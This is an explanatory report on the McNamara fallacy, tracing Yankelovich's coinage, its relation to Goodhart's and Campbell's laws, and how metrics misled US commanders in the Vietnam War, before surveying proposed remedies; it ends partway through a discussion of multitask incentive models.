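# The McNamara fallacy: managing by what is easily measured

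## What the fallacy says and where its name comes from

The McNamara fallacy is the mistake of measuring only what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant or nonexistent. Daniel Yankelovich (1924–2017), an American social scientist who founded a marketing and research firm, described it in the trade magazine *Sales Management* on 15 November 1971. He wrote that a person facing a complex problem "full of intangibles" may choose to "measure only those aspects of the problem that lend themselves to easy quantification". He named the mistake after Robert McNamara, a former president of the Ford Motor Company who served as US Secretary of Defense for much of the Vietnam War. Writers have since applied the phrase to medicine, hiring and schools, but the usual example is the body count, the tally of enemy dead that US commanders used to judge progress in Vietnam.

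A number can mislead the people who rely on it if it leaves out something that matters, if the people it is used to judge change what they do in order to raise it, or if someone counts wrongly. Critics who invoke the fallacy often treat these as one problem, though each would need a different fix. Yankelovich was mostly describing the first.

### The four steps

His definition allows for two motives. The other aspects of the problem may be hard to measure, or the person may assume that they cannot matter much or do not exist. In a second passage from the same article, reproduced with the definition in Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes*, Yankelovich shows how the first motive can turn into the second when people apply "the McNamara discipline" too literally.

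The first step in the fallacy is to measure whatever is easy to measure. Yankelovich did not object to this step, which he called "ok as far as it goes", though people sometimes quote the fallacy as an argument against counting. A car maker that records its buyers' ages and incomes has learned something true and has not yet made a mistake.

The second step is to disregard whatever they cannot measure, or else to give it "an arbitrary quantitative value". Yankelovich called this "artificial and misleading". A little algebra shows where the error comes in. Suppose that the worth of an option is the sum of a measured part, M, and an unmeasured part, U. Option A is better than option B when

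(M_A − M_B) + (U_A − U_B) > 0.

A manager who drops U looks only at the first bracket. The ranking is still right if both brackets have the same sign, or if the second is smaller in size than the first. It is wrong if the second bracket, the unmeasured difference, has the opposite sign and is larger in size, and the manager has no figure that would reveal this. Making up values for U is no safer. If every option gets the same value, the second bracket is zero, which has the same effect as dropping U. If the options get different values, a guess can decide the ranking and be mistaken for data.

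At the third step, people presume that what they can't easily measure "really isn't very important". Yankelovich calls this "blindness". At the earlier steps, a manager might have known that the figures were incomplete and used them anyway for lack of time or money. Now the manager believes that whatever lacks a good measure must be unimportant. This doesn't follow, because the difficulty of measuring something doesn't show how much it matters.

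The fourth step is to say that what can't easily be measured doesn't exist, which Yankelovich called "suicide". The word sounds overwrought, but after this step, unlike the third, it is hard to see how the organisation could correct the error from inside. A manager who thinks customer loyalty is a minor matter may reconsider when customers start to leave. One who denies that loyalty exists will blame something else, and has no reason to pay for a survey that might show otherwise.

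The second step differs by one word between versions. In the text of a speech that Yankelovich gave a month before the article, it covers what people can't *easily* measure, but the magazine version omits "easily". The speech's wording fits the other steps better. It also makes the criticism harder to dismiss, because much of what managers ignore can be measured with some effort. Yankelovich doesn't seem to have wanted less measurement. He measured public attitudes for a living, and in a 2000 PBS interview, which Today in Science History also excerpts, he recalled Senator Moynihan saying that "what counts in American politics is what is measured". He also recalled Moynihan and others regretting that society had no social indicators to match the economists' figures.

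### McNamara, Ford and the name

McNamara (1916–2009) studied economics and philosophy at Berkeley and business at Harvard, where he then taught. In the Second World War he analysed the efficiency of US bombers for the Army Air Forces, according to the Wilson Center's *McNamara, Robert S*. He joined Ford in 1946 as manager of planning and financial analysis, and in November 1960 he became the company's first president from outside the Ford family. Within weeks he accepted John F. Kennedy's offer to run the Defense Department. The department's *Robert S. McNamara* gives his term as 21 January 1961 to 29 February 1968. As secretary, he sponsored programme budgeting, which sorted military spending by purpose instead of by armed service, and systems analysis, which compared different ways of reaching a goal by their cost and expected effect.

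McNamara came to Ford with a group of fellow officers from the Army Air Forces. According to Invention & Technology's *The Outsider*, a wartime colleague named Thornton sent Henry Ford II a telegram on the group's behalf, offering a management "system" they had developed in the service. So by 1971 there was a recognisable method to name a fallacy after, one that had been used in the air force, at Ford and at the Pentagon.

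Yankelovich introduced the name in a speech called "The New Odds", which he gave to the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October 1971. Zornow's *The Meaning of Marketing* (1971) was an address to the same club on the same day, which gives the date some independent support. *Sales Management* published Yankelovich's article, "Interpreting the New Life Styles", a month later. Many later writers cite *Corporate Priorities*, which Yankelovich's firm issued in 1972. If they mean it as the source, the citation is wrong, because the speech and the article came first.

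He was telling people who sold things that their customers had changed. *Role Conflict* (Nason and Armstrong, 1972) cites a Yankelovich speech to the club, quite possibly the same one, for figures on the public's confidence that business could balance profit against service. That confidence averaged 56 per cent in the years up to 1969 and fell to 29 per cent in 1970. A company that watched only its sales and the ages and incomes of its buyers could have missed that shift.

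Accounts differ on whether Yankelovich was thinking of Ford or of Vietnam. An editor's note at Today in Science History explains the name through the war. It says McNamara tracked body counts, sorties and bomb tonnage but neglected morale, political stability and public opinion. Some retellings go further and say Yankelovich blamed the fallacy for America's defeat. That cannot be quite right, because the text dates from 1971, more than three years before the war ended.

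Yankelovich's example in the article came from Ford. According to Jono's post *The McNamara Fallacy*, in the newsletter Sketchplanations, Yankelovich had worked with the company in McNamara's time and presented research on small cars that contained both statistics and findings about what the cars meant to people. The company kept the demographic figures, which Yankelovich thought less significant, and threw out the findings about meaning. He described a "short, fatal step" from admitting that there are intangibles "we can't put on our computers" to deciding to "forget about the intangibles". A reply to a sceptical reader in the post's comments says that, by Yankelovich's own account, the name came from his experience with Ford and not from McNamara's conduct of the war.

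That seems the best explanation of where the name came from, though he may still have had the war in mind. In the speech he said that people had justly celebrated the strengths of McNamara's method "in business and in government", and an American audience in 1971 would almost certainly have thought of Vietnam on hearing McNamara's name. He also took care not to disparage McNamara himself, whom he called "brilliant and dedicated".

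The Ford story is weak evidence of harm. The person telling it is the researcher whose findings the company discarded, and nothing in it shows that Ford sold fewer cars as a result. McNamara's management also had successes there, and the Wilson Center notes that he received substantial credit for Ford's postwar expansion. The story does show somebody taking the second step in an ordinary meeting, with no enemy to deceive them and no bonus at stake.

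### Earlier and later versions

The idea predates the name: in 1921 the British statistician George Udny Yule warned psychologists that a "lust for measurement" might result in their measuring something other than what they wanted, "and perhaps forgetting the difference", or ignoring some things "because they cannot be measured". CAUSEweb's *Quote* reproduces the passage, along with a looser paraphrase that circulates more widely. The paraphrase includes Yule's point about measuring the wrong thing but omits his point about ignoring things, which is the closest to Yankelovich's.

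A year before Yankelovich, the historian David Hackett Fischer described a similar "quantitative fallacy" in *Historians' Fallacies* (1970), the belief that the facts historians can count best are the most important. Some writers treat the two names as synonyms, but Fischer was writing about how scholars choose evidence, while Yankelovich was concerned with people making decisions. Yankelovich also added that people can go from ignoring what they can't easily measure to denying that it exists.

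The management writer Charles Handy later introduced Yankelovich's phrase to a much larger readership in *The Empty Raincoat* (1994). Kelleher (2021), in *'McNamara's' and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*, credits Handy with popularising it but dates the book to 1984, although the paper's reference list gives the correct year.

The phrase had also taken on a broader meaning by the time it reached dentistry. Kelleher applies it whenever somebody measures something unimportant and claims it is "a valid surrogate" for something important that it does not accurately track. That mistake is relying on a bad proxy, where a proxy is a measure that stands in for a goal that is harder to observe. Yankelovich's manager commits the fallacy by leaving out the meaning of a small car, whether or not the manager claims that age and income stand in for it. The two mistakes often occur together, but either can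 occur alone.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two other ideas from the 1970s turn up in nearly every discussion of the fallacy, and people often treat all three as one.

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, wrote about British monetary policy. Economists had found what looked like stable statistical relations between the quantity of money and other variables, such as interest rates, and officials hoped to use them to guide policy. Goodhart observed that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". When the authorities began to act on a relation, banks and borrowers had reason to change the behavior that had produced it, and it no longer held.

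In its best-known version, Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people adopt it as a target. That wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about the auditing of British universities. Jono, like many others, attributes it to Goodhart alone. Strathern's version covers any score that somebody has a reason to improve, so it is broader than Goodhart's original, which was about a relation between quantities that a central bank wanted to exploit.

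The psychologist Donald Campbell, who specialised in evaluating social programmes, independently reached a similar conclusion. Campbell (1976) wrote in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it becomes, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it is supposed to track. One of his examples was the share of crimes that a police force clears up. Detectives can raise this figure by offering a burglar leniency in return for confessing to other burglaries. The figure is then wrong, and justice also suffers because burglars with more confessions to offer get better bargains. Campbell also mentioned the body count in passing.

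Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell all described what happens when people respond to a measure. The McNamara fallacy is an error in the reasoning of the person judging, so it can occur even when they are judging objects, which can't respond to being measured. Jono first met the idea in an article about bicycles. Buyers give weight too much attention because it is easy to report and compare, unlike handling and reliability.

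In this report, *omission* means the harm that occurs when a measure leaves out something that matters, even though nobody has manipulated the measure. *Pressure* means the harm that occurs when people change their behaviour to raise a measure that others use to judge them.

Knowledge at Wharton makes a related distinction between measuring to diagnose and measuring to reward and punish. A police department that uses crime reports to decide where to send its squad cars is diagnosing. People start gaming the numbers when managers attach rewards and penalties to them. This explains the source of the pressure well, but numbers used only for diagnosis can also leave things out. If people in one district have stopped reporting burglaries, the department will send its cars elsewhere even though no officer has manipulated the figures.

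Campbell seems to have seen overreliance on numbers and the corruption of indicators as separate problems, because he discusses them far apart in his paper. Early on, he sides with critics who complained of "over dependence upon a few quantified abstractions" and of the neglect of qualitative evidence that contradicted them. This is very nearly Yankelovich's complaint. Campbell lists it among the difficulties that would remain even if programme evaluators ran society themselves, solely to get clear results. He discusses the corruption of indicators much later, when he turns to politics.

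### A call centre

A hypothetical office takes calls from customers in order to solve their problems. Staff can use method X, which keeps calls short, or method Y, which gives each caller more time.

| Arrangement | Calls per day | Problems solved per day | Solved per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 50 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Method Y | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Method Y, with pay per call | 70 | 14 | 0.20 |

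A manager who counts calls compares 50 with 40 and picks X. The office then solves ten fewer problems a day than it could have. Every counted call took place, the staff worked honestly by the method they were given, and nobody had an incentive to mislead. The loss comes entirely from leaving solved problems out of the comparison.

If the phone system had logged each transferred call twice, so that X really handled only 35 calls, that would be bad measurement, which an engineer could fix. But the fix would improve the manager's choice only by luck, because the manager would then choose Y for handling more calls, 40 rather than 35, still without asking how many problems either method solves.

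Now suppose the office uses method Y and the manager starts paying staff for each call they take. Calls rise from 40 a day to 70, but staff solve only 14 problems. Anyone who had studied the office beforehand would have found that staff solved 0.75 problems per call, and might have forecast 52 or 53 solved problems from 70 calls. That ratio was accurate when staff had no reason to hurry, but the payment gave them one, and the ratio fell to 0.2. This is an example of both pressure and Goodhart's law.

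Pressure on staff can corrupt a figure even when the manager has not committed the McNamara fallacy. A manager who correctly saw solving problems as the goal might count solved problems and pay staff for them, and some staff would then start to mark cases as solved when they weren't.

Even so, the fallacy makes the second kind of trouble more likely. A manager who has stopped at Yankelovich's first step, and remembers that calls are only part of the job, will probably hesitate to pay for calls alone. By the third or fourth step, the manager believes that only calls matter, so paying for calls seems the same as paying for the whole job. And a manager who never thought solved problems worth counting will see in the monthly report that calls are up by 75 per cent, but will not notice that solved problems have fallen by more than half.

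## The Vietnam body count and the dispute over it

In the Second World War, American commanders could follow their progress on a map. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of the US Army's measurements in Vietnam, opens with the Normandy campaign, where officers counted troops ashore, territory captured and, for three slow weeks in July 1944, hedgerows. Vietnam had no front line. The South Vietnamese government, which the United States was trying to keep in power, already held the whole country in theory, and taking a village meant little if the Viet Cong, the southern communist insurgents, came back after the troops left.

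So American officials looked for other numbers. Moïse notes in *The War in Numbers* that the things they could count most accurately were often their own side's efforts, such as fortified hamlets built or supplies handed out. These counts were little help in judging whether the government was gaining on the insurgents. In 1964 American advisers began to judge South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched each month. According to a Vietnamese officer who commanded the patrols, crews then went where there were the most boats and neglected the places where they were more likely to find the enemy.

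The US government never allowed large ground invasions of North Vietnam or Laos, so the military relied heavily on attrition, which meant killing or capturing enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. This strategy made enemy deaths the central number. At a summit in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave several goals to General William Westmoreland, head of Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the US headquarters in Saigon. One was to inflict losses as fast as the enemy could field troops. The moment when losses overtook replacements became known as the "crossover point".

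If the enemy brings in R soldiers in a month and loses L, enemy strength changes by R − L, which is negative past the crossover point. MACV estimated L mainly from the body count. It added 28 men for every 100 bodies, rising to 35 by 1967, to allow for those who later died of wounds or could never fight again. A battalion that invented 100 bodies in 1967 therefore added 135 men to the enemy's estimated losses. R was harder to know because it depended on recruiting in villages that the Americans did not control and on how many men North Vietnam's government chose to send.

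### The case against McNamara

The story that best fits Yankelovich's definition dates from early 1962. McNamara was drawing up a list of measures for tracking the war, and Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general with long experience of fighting insurgencies, told him the list lacked an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled this in and asked what it was. Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara erased it, saying sarcastically that Lansdale couldn't measure it. Rufus Phillips, who led counterinsurgency work in Vietnam, tells the story in his memoir, *Why Vietnam Matters*. According to the Pritzker Military Museum & Library's summary of the book, Lansdale struggled to convince a "dismissive" McNamara that the attitudes and spirit of the Vietnamese people mattered.

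In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam describes a 1965 briefing at Danang. A Marine colonel was explaining the terrain and the enemy's position when McNamara interrupted to restate it all in statistics. The colonel then gave the rest of the briefing in numbers and percentages. McNamara later called him one of the finest officers he had ever met.

Both storytellers had taken sides. Phillips's book champions Lansdale, and McNamara had complained about Halberstam to President Kennedy in October 1963, according to a White House recording transcribed in University of Virginia Press' *Lyndon B. Johnson, John F. Kennedy, George W. Ball, David E. Bell*. The generals' criticism is harder to dismiss because they had run the system and had every reason to defend it. Douglas Kinnard, himself a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and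 61 per cent said that units often inflated the body count. One called it "totally worthless", and another thought the false reporting had stained the Army's honour.

If all this is right, the critics have a strong case, because McNamara left out the people whose loyalty was at stake in the war and taught his subordinates to bring him numbers, and the number they brought him most often, the body count, was false.

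### From record to goal

Campbell thought the body count had begun as a reform. Early in the war, he wrote, nobody could verify the American and South Vietnamese estimates of enemy casualties, which were unbelievably large. Officials then switched to counting only bodies the enemy left on the battlefield, even though this might miss many deaths. The 1963 recording supports him. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Kennedy that he was growing less sure of the figures on the Viet Cong, but that "they're now actually counting the bodies", which gave them their only firm data on the enemy.

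According to Campbell, the trouble came when commanders used the same number to grade battalions. Units acquired a new goal, "having bodies to count", which supplemented or replaced older ones such as controlling territory. *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017) explains why field officers responded so strongly to it. They usually held a command for six or twelve months, which was long enough to go looking for a fight but too short to rebuild a district or win support for a government. An officer could also miss a promotion because of a low count. Norman Schwarzkopf, who later commanded US forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, recalled superiors radioing after a battle to ask for his count and telling him to make one up when he said he didn't know.

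Campbell also blamed the count for the massacre at My Lai, where American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed villagers on 16 March 1968. He wrote that Lieutenant William Calley, who took part, was getting bodies for a weekly effectiveness report. According to *Performance Measurement in Military Operations* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012), Westmoreland gave the brigade a special commendation for the 128 enemy dead it claimed there. But the commendation came after the killings and doesn't establish why the soldiers fired. Campbell gives no evidence about Calley's motives, and he admits that his examples are mostly anecdotal.

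Operation Speedy Express, which ran in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969, is better evidence because the figures look wrong. The 9th Infantry Division, under Major General Julian Ewell, a keen supporter of the body count, reported 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 captured but recovered only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 dead. Some fighters may have been unarmed, and survivors may have carried off rifles. But the Army's inspector general estimated 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties, so a large share of the reported enemy dead were quite possibly civilians. Officials in charge of pacification, the effort to bring the countryside under government control, were furious that the operation had undone years of work. Westmoreland's successor, Creighton Abrams, promoted Ewell to a higher command.

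McNamara had left office sixteen days before My Lai and about nine months before Speedy Express. He bears some responsibility for My Lai, because the system of rewards had grown up while he was secretary. Responsibility for Speedy Express lies with Ewell, Abrams and the civilians who came after McNamara. Moïse doubts that the military would have been much less attached to statistics without him, and points out that its briefings stayed full of them long after he had left. McNamara may therefore be the wrong person to name the fallacy after, or at least not the only one responsible for it.

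### Was the count really the problem?

Historians have also challenged the standard story that the Army simply used body counts to measure its success. Daddis wrote *No Sure Victory* partly to correct it. The Honolulu goals also included raising the share of the population that lived in secure areas and denying the Viet Cong their bases. Askonas writes that more than 180 metrics reached the American command. According to History News Network's *Judging What's Vital*, the Army in Vietnam was producing 14,000 pounds of reports a day, and later in the war its staff collected data on the attitudes of rural peasants, a factor McNamara had reportedly erased from his list.

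This rules out the crude charge that the generals looked at only one number. But a headquarters can collect 180 measures and still lack the one that would change its mind, and MACV put less effort into analysing its data than into gathering them. Most officers knew that morale and political strength mattered, so they had not reached the "blindness" of Yankelovich's third step. Their superiors wanted reports of progress, however, so the officers used the figures they could get instead. Anyone could then find a statistic to support almost any view of the war.

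The revisionists also defend the total. Askonas argues that the American estimate of enemy dead was off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent. Moïse agrees that the total was roughly right, but for a different reason. Askonas says that the largest share of the count came from artillery and bombing, which staff assessed more cautiously than infantry patrols did. Moïse says that troops could seldom inspect the places they had shelled or bombed, and that the reported counts were wildly exaggerated. In his account, the total was still roughly right because at least as many communist soldiers died where no American could count them, under bombardment, from disease or in fights after which their comrades carried them away.

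It's hard to be as confident as Askonas. The Defense Department estimated that about 950,000 communist troops were killed from 1965 to 1974, but its own officials thought that total should be cut by 30 per cent. Vietnam's defence ministry later reported about 849,000 military dead for 1955 to 1975. A third of those deaths happened outside combat, and the total excludes some 300,000 soldiers who remain missing. Depending on whom one includes, the American total was either far too high or somewhat too low.

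If Moïse is right that the errors cancelled, they did so only in the national total. The Army was using the figures to judge how well colonels did their jobs, and a colonel's report of 50 invented bodies did not become more accurate because 50 soldiers had died unseen in another province. The count could therefore have been a tolerable estimate of L but useless, or worse, for judging units.

If the total was reasonably accurate, the strategy failed for some other reason. Askonas argues that the Americans badly underestimated how many casualties the enemy would accept, and how far the enemy could control its own losses by declining to fight. McNamara had noticed part of this early on. In the 1963 recording, he told Kennedy it was "of great concern" that the Viet Cong could replace their dead.

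Askonas presents this as an alternative to the usual criticism of metrics, but it also sounds a lot like Yankelovich's criticism. Attrition could work only if the United States could inflict enough losses to exhaust Hanoi's willingness to keep losing men. That willingness was intangible, and nobody had measured how many losses would exhaust it. The planners in effect assumed a number, which is the other half of Yankelovich's second step, and counting bodies more accurately would not have shown them that the number was wrong.

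### Bad news in the right numbers

Officials twice rejected figures that pointed in the right direction. On 22 October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau sent Rusk a memorandum titled "Statistics on the War Effort in South Vietnam Show Unfavorable Trends". According to its abstract, reproduced in the State Department's *205. Editorial Note*, Viet Cong casualties, weapons losses and defections had been falling since July while Viet Cong attacks had been rising. The South Vietnamese government's military position might have slipped back by six months to a year. The analysts read the fall in casualties together with the rise in attacks. Taken alone, the fall could have been good news, since a beaten enemy has fewer men to lose. They also warned that the statistics were not entirely trustworthy.

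The analysts had used the kind of numbers McNamara himself relied on. A later State Department review, excerpted in National Security Archive's *The Trouble With Diem*, points out that even the military's own indicators showed the shift. McNamara was furious about the analysis, according to Moïse, and asked Rusk to make sure nothing like it happened again. His anger may have been partly about diplomats judging the military's work. But the analysts had read the trend correctly. By December McNamara was admitting that the war was going badly. MACV's own report on 1963, available in Washington by February 1964, showed downward trends in almost every area, according to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 1*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war.

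So in 1963 the easily counted measures were enough to reveal the trouble, but McNamara didn't want to hear about it. This doesn't fit the McNamara fallacy as Yankelovich described it, because a man who trusted only numbers would have believed the memorandum.

The second episode concerns enemy strength, which should have been a check on the body count. According to official statistics, the war had reached the crossover point in December 1966. If so, enemy strength should have been shrinking in 1967. But MACV's intelligence staff found that they had been undercounting guerrillas, militia and political workers. Westmoreland blocked the correction because he worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react.

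By that summer even the lowest defensible figures implied a total well over 400,000, while the total already given to the press was 297,000. Abrams and Westmoreland suggested leaving out the militias. In October the official total fell from 295,840 to 235,852 because it no longer included the militias or the political workers. MACV came to undercount regular troops as well. When the Tet Offensive, a nationwide communist attack, began at the end of January 1968, MACV listed 55,744 soldiers in North Vietnamese army units in the South. By July it had conceded that the figure had been 93,501.

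Moïse thinks honest figures might have led people to take warnings of the offensive more seriously. The episode also weakens Askonas's claim that the worst problems lay in the field and not at headquarters, because senior officers in Saigon were distorting the other half of the crossover calculation. His claim may still hold for the body count.

### Rating the hamlets

If the trouble was that the Americans measured killing and left out politics, a measure of political control should have helped. They built one in 1967, the Hamlet Evaluation System, which was supposed to rate every hamlet in South Vietnam on security and on social and economic conditions, using six categories. Moïse gives the number of hamlets in each category.

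| Category | Who controlled the hamlet | January 1967 | January 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Government, with insurgents essentially gone and good services | 156 | 440 |
| B and C | Government, reasonably securely, with some insurgents possible and weaker services | 4,544 | 8,734 |
| D | Contested, with a strong insurgent presence at night | 2,347 | 1,471 |
| E | Insurgents at night, with government programmes weak even by day | 903 | 96 |
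| VC | Viet Cong, openly | 3,880 | 599 |
| Total | | 11,830 | 11,340 |

The share of hamlets in the top three categories rose from 40 per cent to 81 per cent, but it is unclear how much of this rise was real. The Vietnamese and American officers who could influence the ratings often stood to benefit in their careers if their areas seemed to be improving, and they often made things look better than they were. The government also sometimes did not recognise a community as a hamlet if the insurgents ran it, which kept some of the worst places off the list.

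The ratings could also mislead even when nobody had distorted them. American and South Vietnamese bombing and shelling drove almost everyone out of some insurgent areas. When those people moved to government-held areas, the share of the population under government control rose, though nobody had won their loyalty.

Still, the system was better than its reputation, and Moïse judges it probably more realistic than either the body count or the estimates of enemy strength. It could show setbacks, such as the fall in the share of hamlets in the top three categories from 45 per cent in January 1968 to 40 per cent in May, after the Tet Offensive. Much of the later improvement was real but shallow, because the policy by then was to establish at least superficial control in as many places as possible. Less than 4 per cent of hamlets were in category A at the start of 1970. Measuring control of the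 hamlets did help, but officers' career interests biased the ratings as they had biased the body count.

### How a true number can produce false optimism

Blanken and Lepore model why a metric misleads leaders when they use it both to get information and to reward the people they are watching. The "principal", here the president and senior advisers, cares about a goal such as a stable South Vietnam. The principal can't observe the goal, the military's actions or conditions on the ground, and sees only a metric such as enemy dead. The "agent", the military, is either a type that pursues the goal whatever the metric is or a type that pursues the metric.

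Suppose that the principal thinks there is a probability μ that the military is pursuing the goal. After seeing a value of the metric, ρ, the principal's estimate of progress is

E[v | ρ] = μ × E[v | ρ, pursuing the goal] + (1 − μ) × E[v | ρ, pursuing the metric].

As an invented example, 1,000 enemy dead would mean 10 points of progress if officers killed only where it helped the government, and 2 points if they killed wherever they could raise the count. A president who thinks the two cases equally likely expects 6 points. If officers are chasing the count, actual progress is 2 points, and the president will be too optimistic for any μ above zero.

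Blanken and Lepore leave false reporting out of their model, so even an accurate body count would produce the same error. They contrast Vietnam with the Second World War, when most soldiers were draftees who had to serve until the war ended and could get home by winning it. A soldier in Vietnam went home after a year, whoever was winning, and a career officer spent that year trying to earn a promotion. The number of enemy dead could therefore be a useful guide in the Second World War but a misleading one in Vietnam.

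The model fits Vietnam less neatly than they suggest. Their proof requires that, if the military's actions stay the same, any change in conditions that raises the metric also brings the goal nearer. But if Hanoi sends more troops south, there are more to kill, and the count may rise while the war gets worse. Their main example of optimism is Westmoreland's public confidence in November 1967, but in their model Westmoreland is part of the agent, and his headquarters had just spent months keeping estimates of enemy strength down. The model is more convincing about Washington, where officials had only a poor idea of how the Army was using its firepower.

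The evidence for omission is strongest among the people who set the strategy. The x-factor story is a single anecdote from a partisan, but planners did base their strategy on Hanoi's breaking point without knowing where it was, and the body count gave commanders no reason to weigh the civilians they killed or the support they lost. Pressure accounts for most of the damage in the field, from the fishing boats to Speedy Express, and for the upward bias in the hamlet ratings. In October 1963, and again with the strength estimates of 1967, analysts had measured something that mattered well enough to be useful, and their superiors rejected the evidence. The 1967 rejection was also partly a result of pressure, since Westmoreland expected others to judge him by the total.

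## Better measurement, more judgement or weaker incentives

McNamara never accepted that counting had been the mistake. In a 1967 speech, as protests against the war grew, he granted that no chart could capture every human situation, but argued that anyone who doesn't quantify what they can is settling for "something less than the full range of reason". In his memoir, *In Retrospect* (1995), he wrote that he and his colleagues had been "terribly wrong" about the war, and that many of its statistics were "misleading or erroneous". He also accepted that nobody can quantify honour or beauty, but insisted that "things you can count, you ought to count", including loss of life. Kenneth Cukier and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger call him unrepentant in MIT Technology Review's *The Dictatorship of Data*, which quotes both the speech and the memoir.

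Yankelovich did not object to measuring what is easy to measure, so he could have agreed with that last remark. But it leaves open what to do about what is hard to measure. Other writers have proposed finding ways to measure it, leaving it to people's judgement, or tying less of people's pay to what is easy to count.

### Measuring what looks unmeasurable

Douglas Hubbard, a consultant who advises companies on difficult decisions, thinks managers give up on measurement too early because they expect too much of it. He defines measurement as "a quantitatively expressed reduction of uncertainty based on one or more observations" (quoted in *'How to Measure Anything' by Douglas W. Hubbard*, 2015), so a measurement can be rough and still be useful. He argues that anything people care about must make some detectable difference to the world, and that if they can detect it, they can detect more or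 less of it and so measure it.

He also has a rule for choosing what to measure: work out how much the information could improve the decision. Suppose a car maker is choosing between designs A and B. Costs and expected sales put A ahead by $10 million, give or take $1 million. Nobody has studied what the designs mean to buyers, but managers think there is an 80 per cent chance that this makes no difference and a 20 per cent chance that it favours B by $40 million. On average A is ahead by 10 − 0.2 × 40 = $2 million, so they would choose A. If they could first learn from a perfect survey which case was true, they would choose A only when it was better, and their average gain over always choosing B would rise to 0.8 × 10 = $8 million. The survey is therefore worth up to $6 million. A better estimate of costs and sales is worth nothing, because A stays ahead on average whether the true figure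 is $9 million or $11 million.

Companies tend to pay for the second kind of study. In *Explaining ‘How to Measure Anything’*, an article written with Douglas Samuelson, Hubbard (2014) reports that in more than 80 analyses of major decisions, clients had almost never been measuring what they most needed to know. He calls this the "measurement inversion". It is close to the McNamara fallacy, although he recommends more measurement. His evidence comes from his own clients, and he sells the measurement he recommends, so how often he finds the problem should probably not be given much weight.

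The method also addresses Yankelovich's complaint about arbitrary values. Hubbard asks people for a range or a probability, and trains them to match their stated confidence to how often they are right. Before training, people who said they were 90 per cent certain might be right less than 60 per cent of the time. After about half a day of training, he says, about 80 per cent of people were almost perfectly calibrated.

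Something detectable may not be detectable in time. Hanoi's willingness to keep losing men had observable effects, but American planners would have struggled to observe its limit before reaching it. Estimating that limit as a range, wide enough to reflect how little they knew, might still have helped by showing how much of the strategy rested on a guess.

Better information also helps only if it reaches someone who will use it. According to Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger, Google kept asking job candidates for their university entrance test scores and grades long after finding in its own studies that those scores did not correlate with job performance. A measure good enough to inform a decision may also become unreliable when it is used to reward people, as the career pressures on the Hamlet Evaluation System's raters suggest.

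### Judgement and formulas

In *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), the historian Jerry Muller objects to what he calls "metric fixation". This includes the beliefs that organisations can and should replace judgement based on experience with standardised numbers, and that the best way to motivate people is to attach rewards and penalties to those numbers. In an article adapted from the book for Knowledge at Wharton, he writes that when surgeons' success rates become public, some surgeons refuse to operate on patients with complex problems. A reader who saw only the rates might conclude that those surgeons had improved.

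Muller accepts the use of metrics. In *How to Cure a Bad Case of Metric Fixation*, Kinni quotes his conclusion that the issue is "metrics as informing judgment", which includes knowing how much weight to give them. Somebody has to decide whether to measure, what to measure and whether to attach a reward. Muller also thinks that some valuable things, such as mentoring and cooperation, should be evaluated by people who know the work.

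Muller's disagreement with Hubbard is partly about words. If a head of department rates each colleague's mentoring from one to five, Muller might call that judgement and Hubbard would call it measurement. They differ more seriously over whether an experienced person should weigh all the evidence, including such ratings, or a formula should combine it.

Psychologists have studied this question for decades, and their results challenge Muller's view. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), analysed 136 studies that compared two ways of predicting human health and behaviour: people weighing the evidence in their heads, and a formula or other fixed procedure. On average the mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, and the human judges did substantially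 better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

Hubbard cites an older tally in which models clearly outperformed experts in 144 of 150 studies. Much of the gap between this tally and Grove and colleagues' less lopsided one may come from how ties are counted. If a formula that merely equals the expert counts as a success because it is cheaper, Grove and colleagues' total rises to between 114 and 128 of 136.

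However, these studies can't settle the argument about the McNamara fallacy, because researchers can only score predictions against recorded outcomes, such as a diagnosis, a grade or an arrest. Suppose a formula predicts medical students' exam marks better than the school's interviewers do. The interviewers may also have been picking people who would be kind to frightened patients, or people who resembled themselves. If nobody recorded those qualities, the comparison can't take them into account. So the evidence favours formulas for predicting recorded outcomes, but we can't use it to judge how the two methods compare on unrecorded ones.

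Campbell proposed using people's judgement to check the figures. He wanted evaluators of a social programme to systematically collect the opinions of its staff, its clients and the people around them. If these opinions contradicted the figures, evaluators should treat the figures as suspect until they understood why. He compared this to a physics laboratory, where people often discover that a meter is broken because they already have some idea of what it ought to show. But he opposed dropping the numbers altogether. He criticised a plan to send five anthropologists to study one city's schools for five years, because they would arrive after the new programme had started and would have no similar school system for comparison.

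### Paying less for what is easy to measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom sought to explain why so many employers offer a fixed wage even when they have a good measure of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. They argue that most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus for one changes how much attention the others get.

The simplest version of their model has a worker with one task that the employer can measure and another that the employer can't.

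1. The worker doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours, and will do that much for a fixed wage.
2. With a fixed wage, neither task pays more than the other, so the worker is willing to divide the hours as the employer asks.
3. If the employer adds a bonus for the measured task, an hour spent on it earns extra money. An hour on the unmeasured task is just as tiring and earns nothing extra, so the worker stops doing it.
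4. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer has paid a bonus and got nothing of value.

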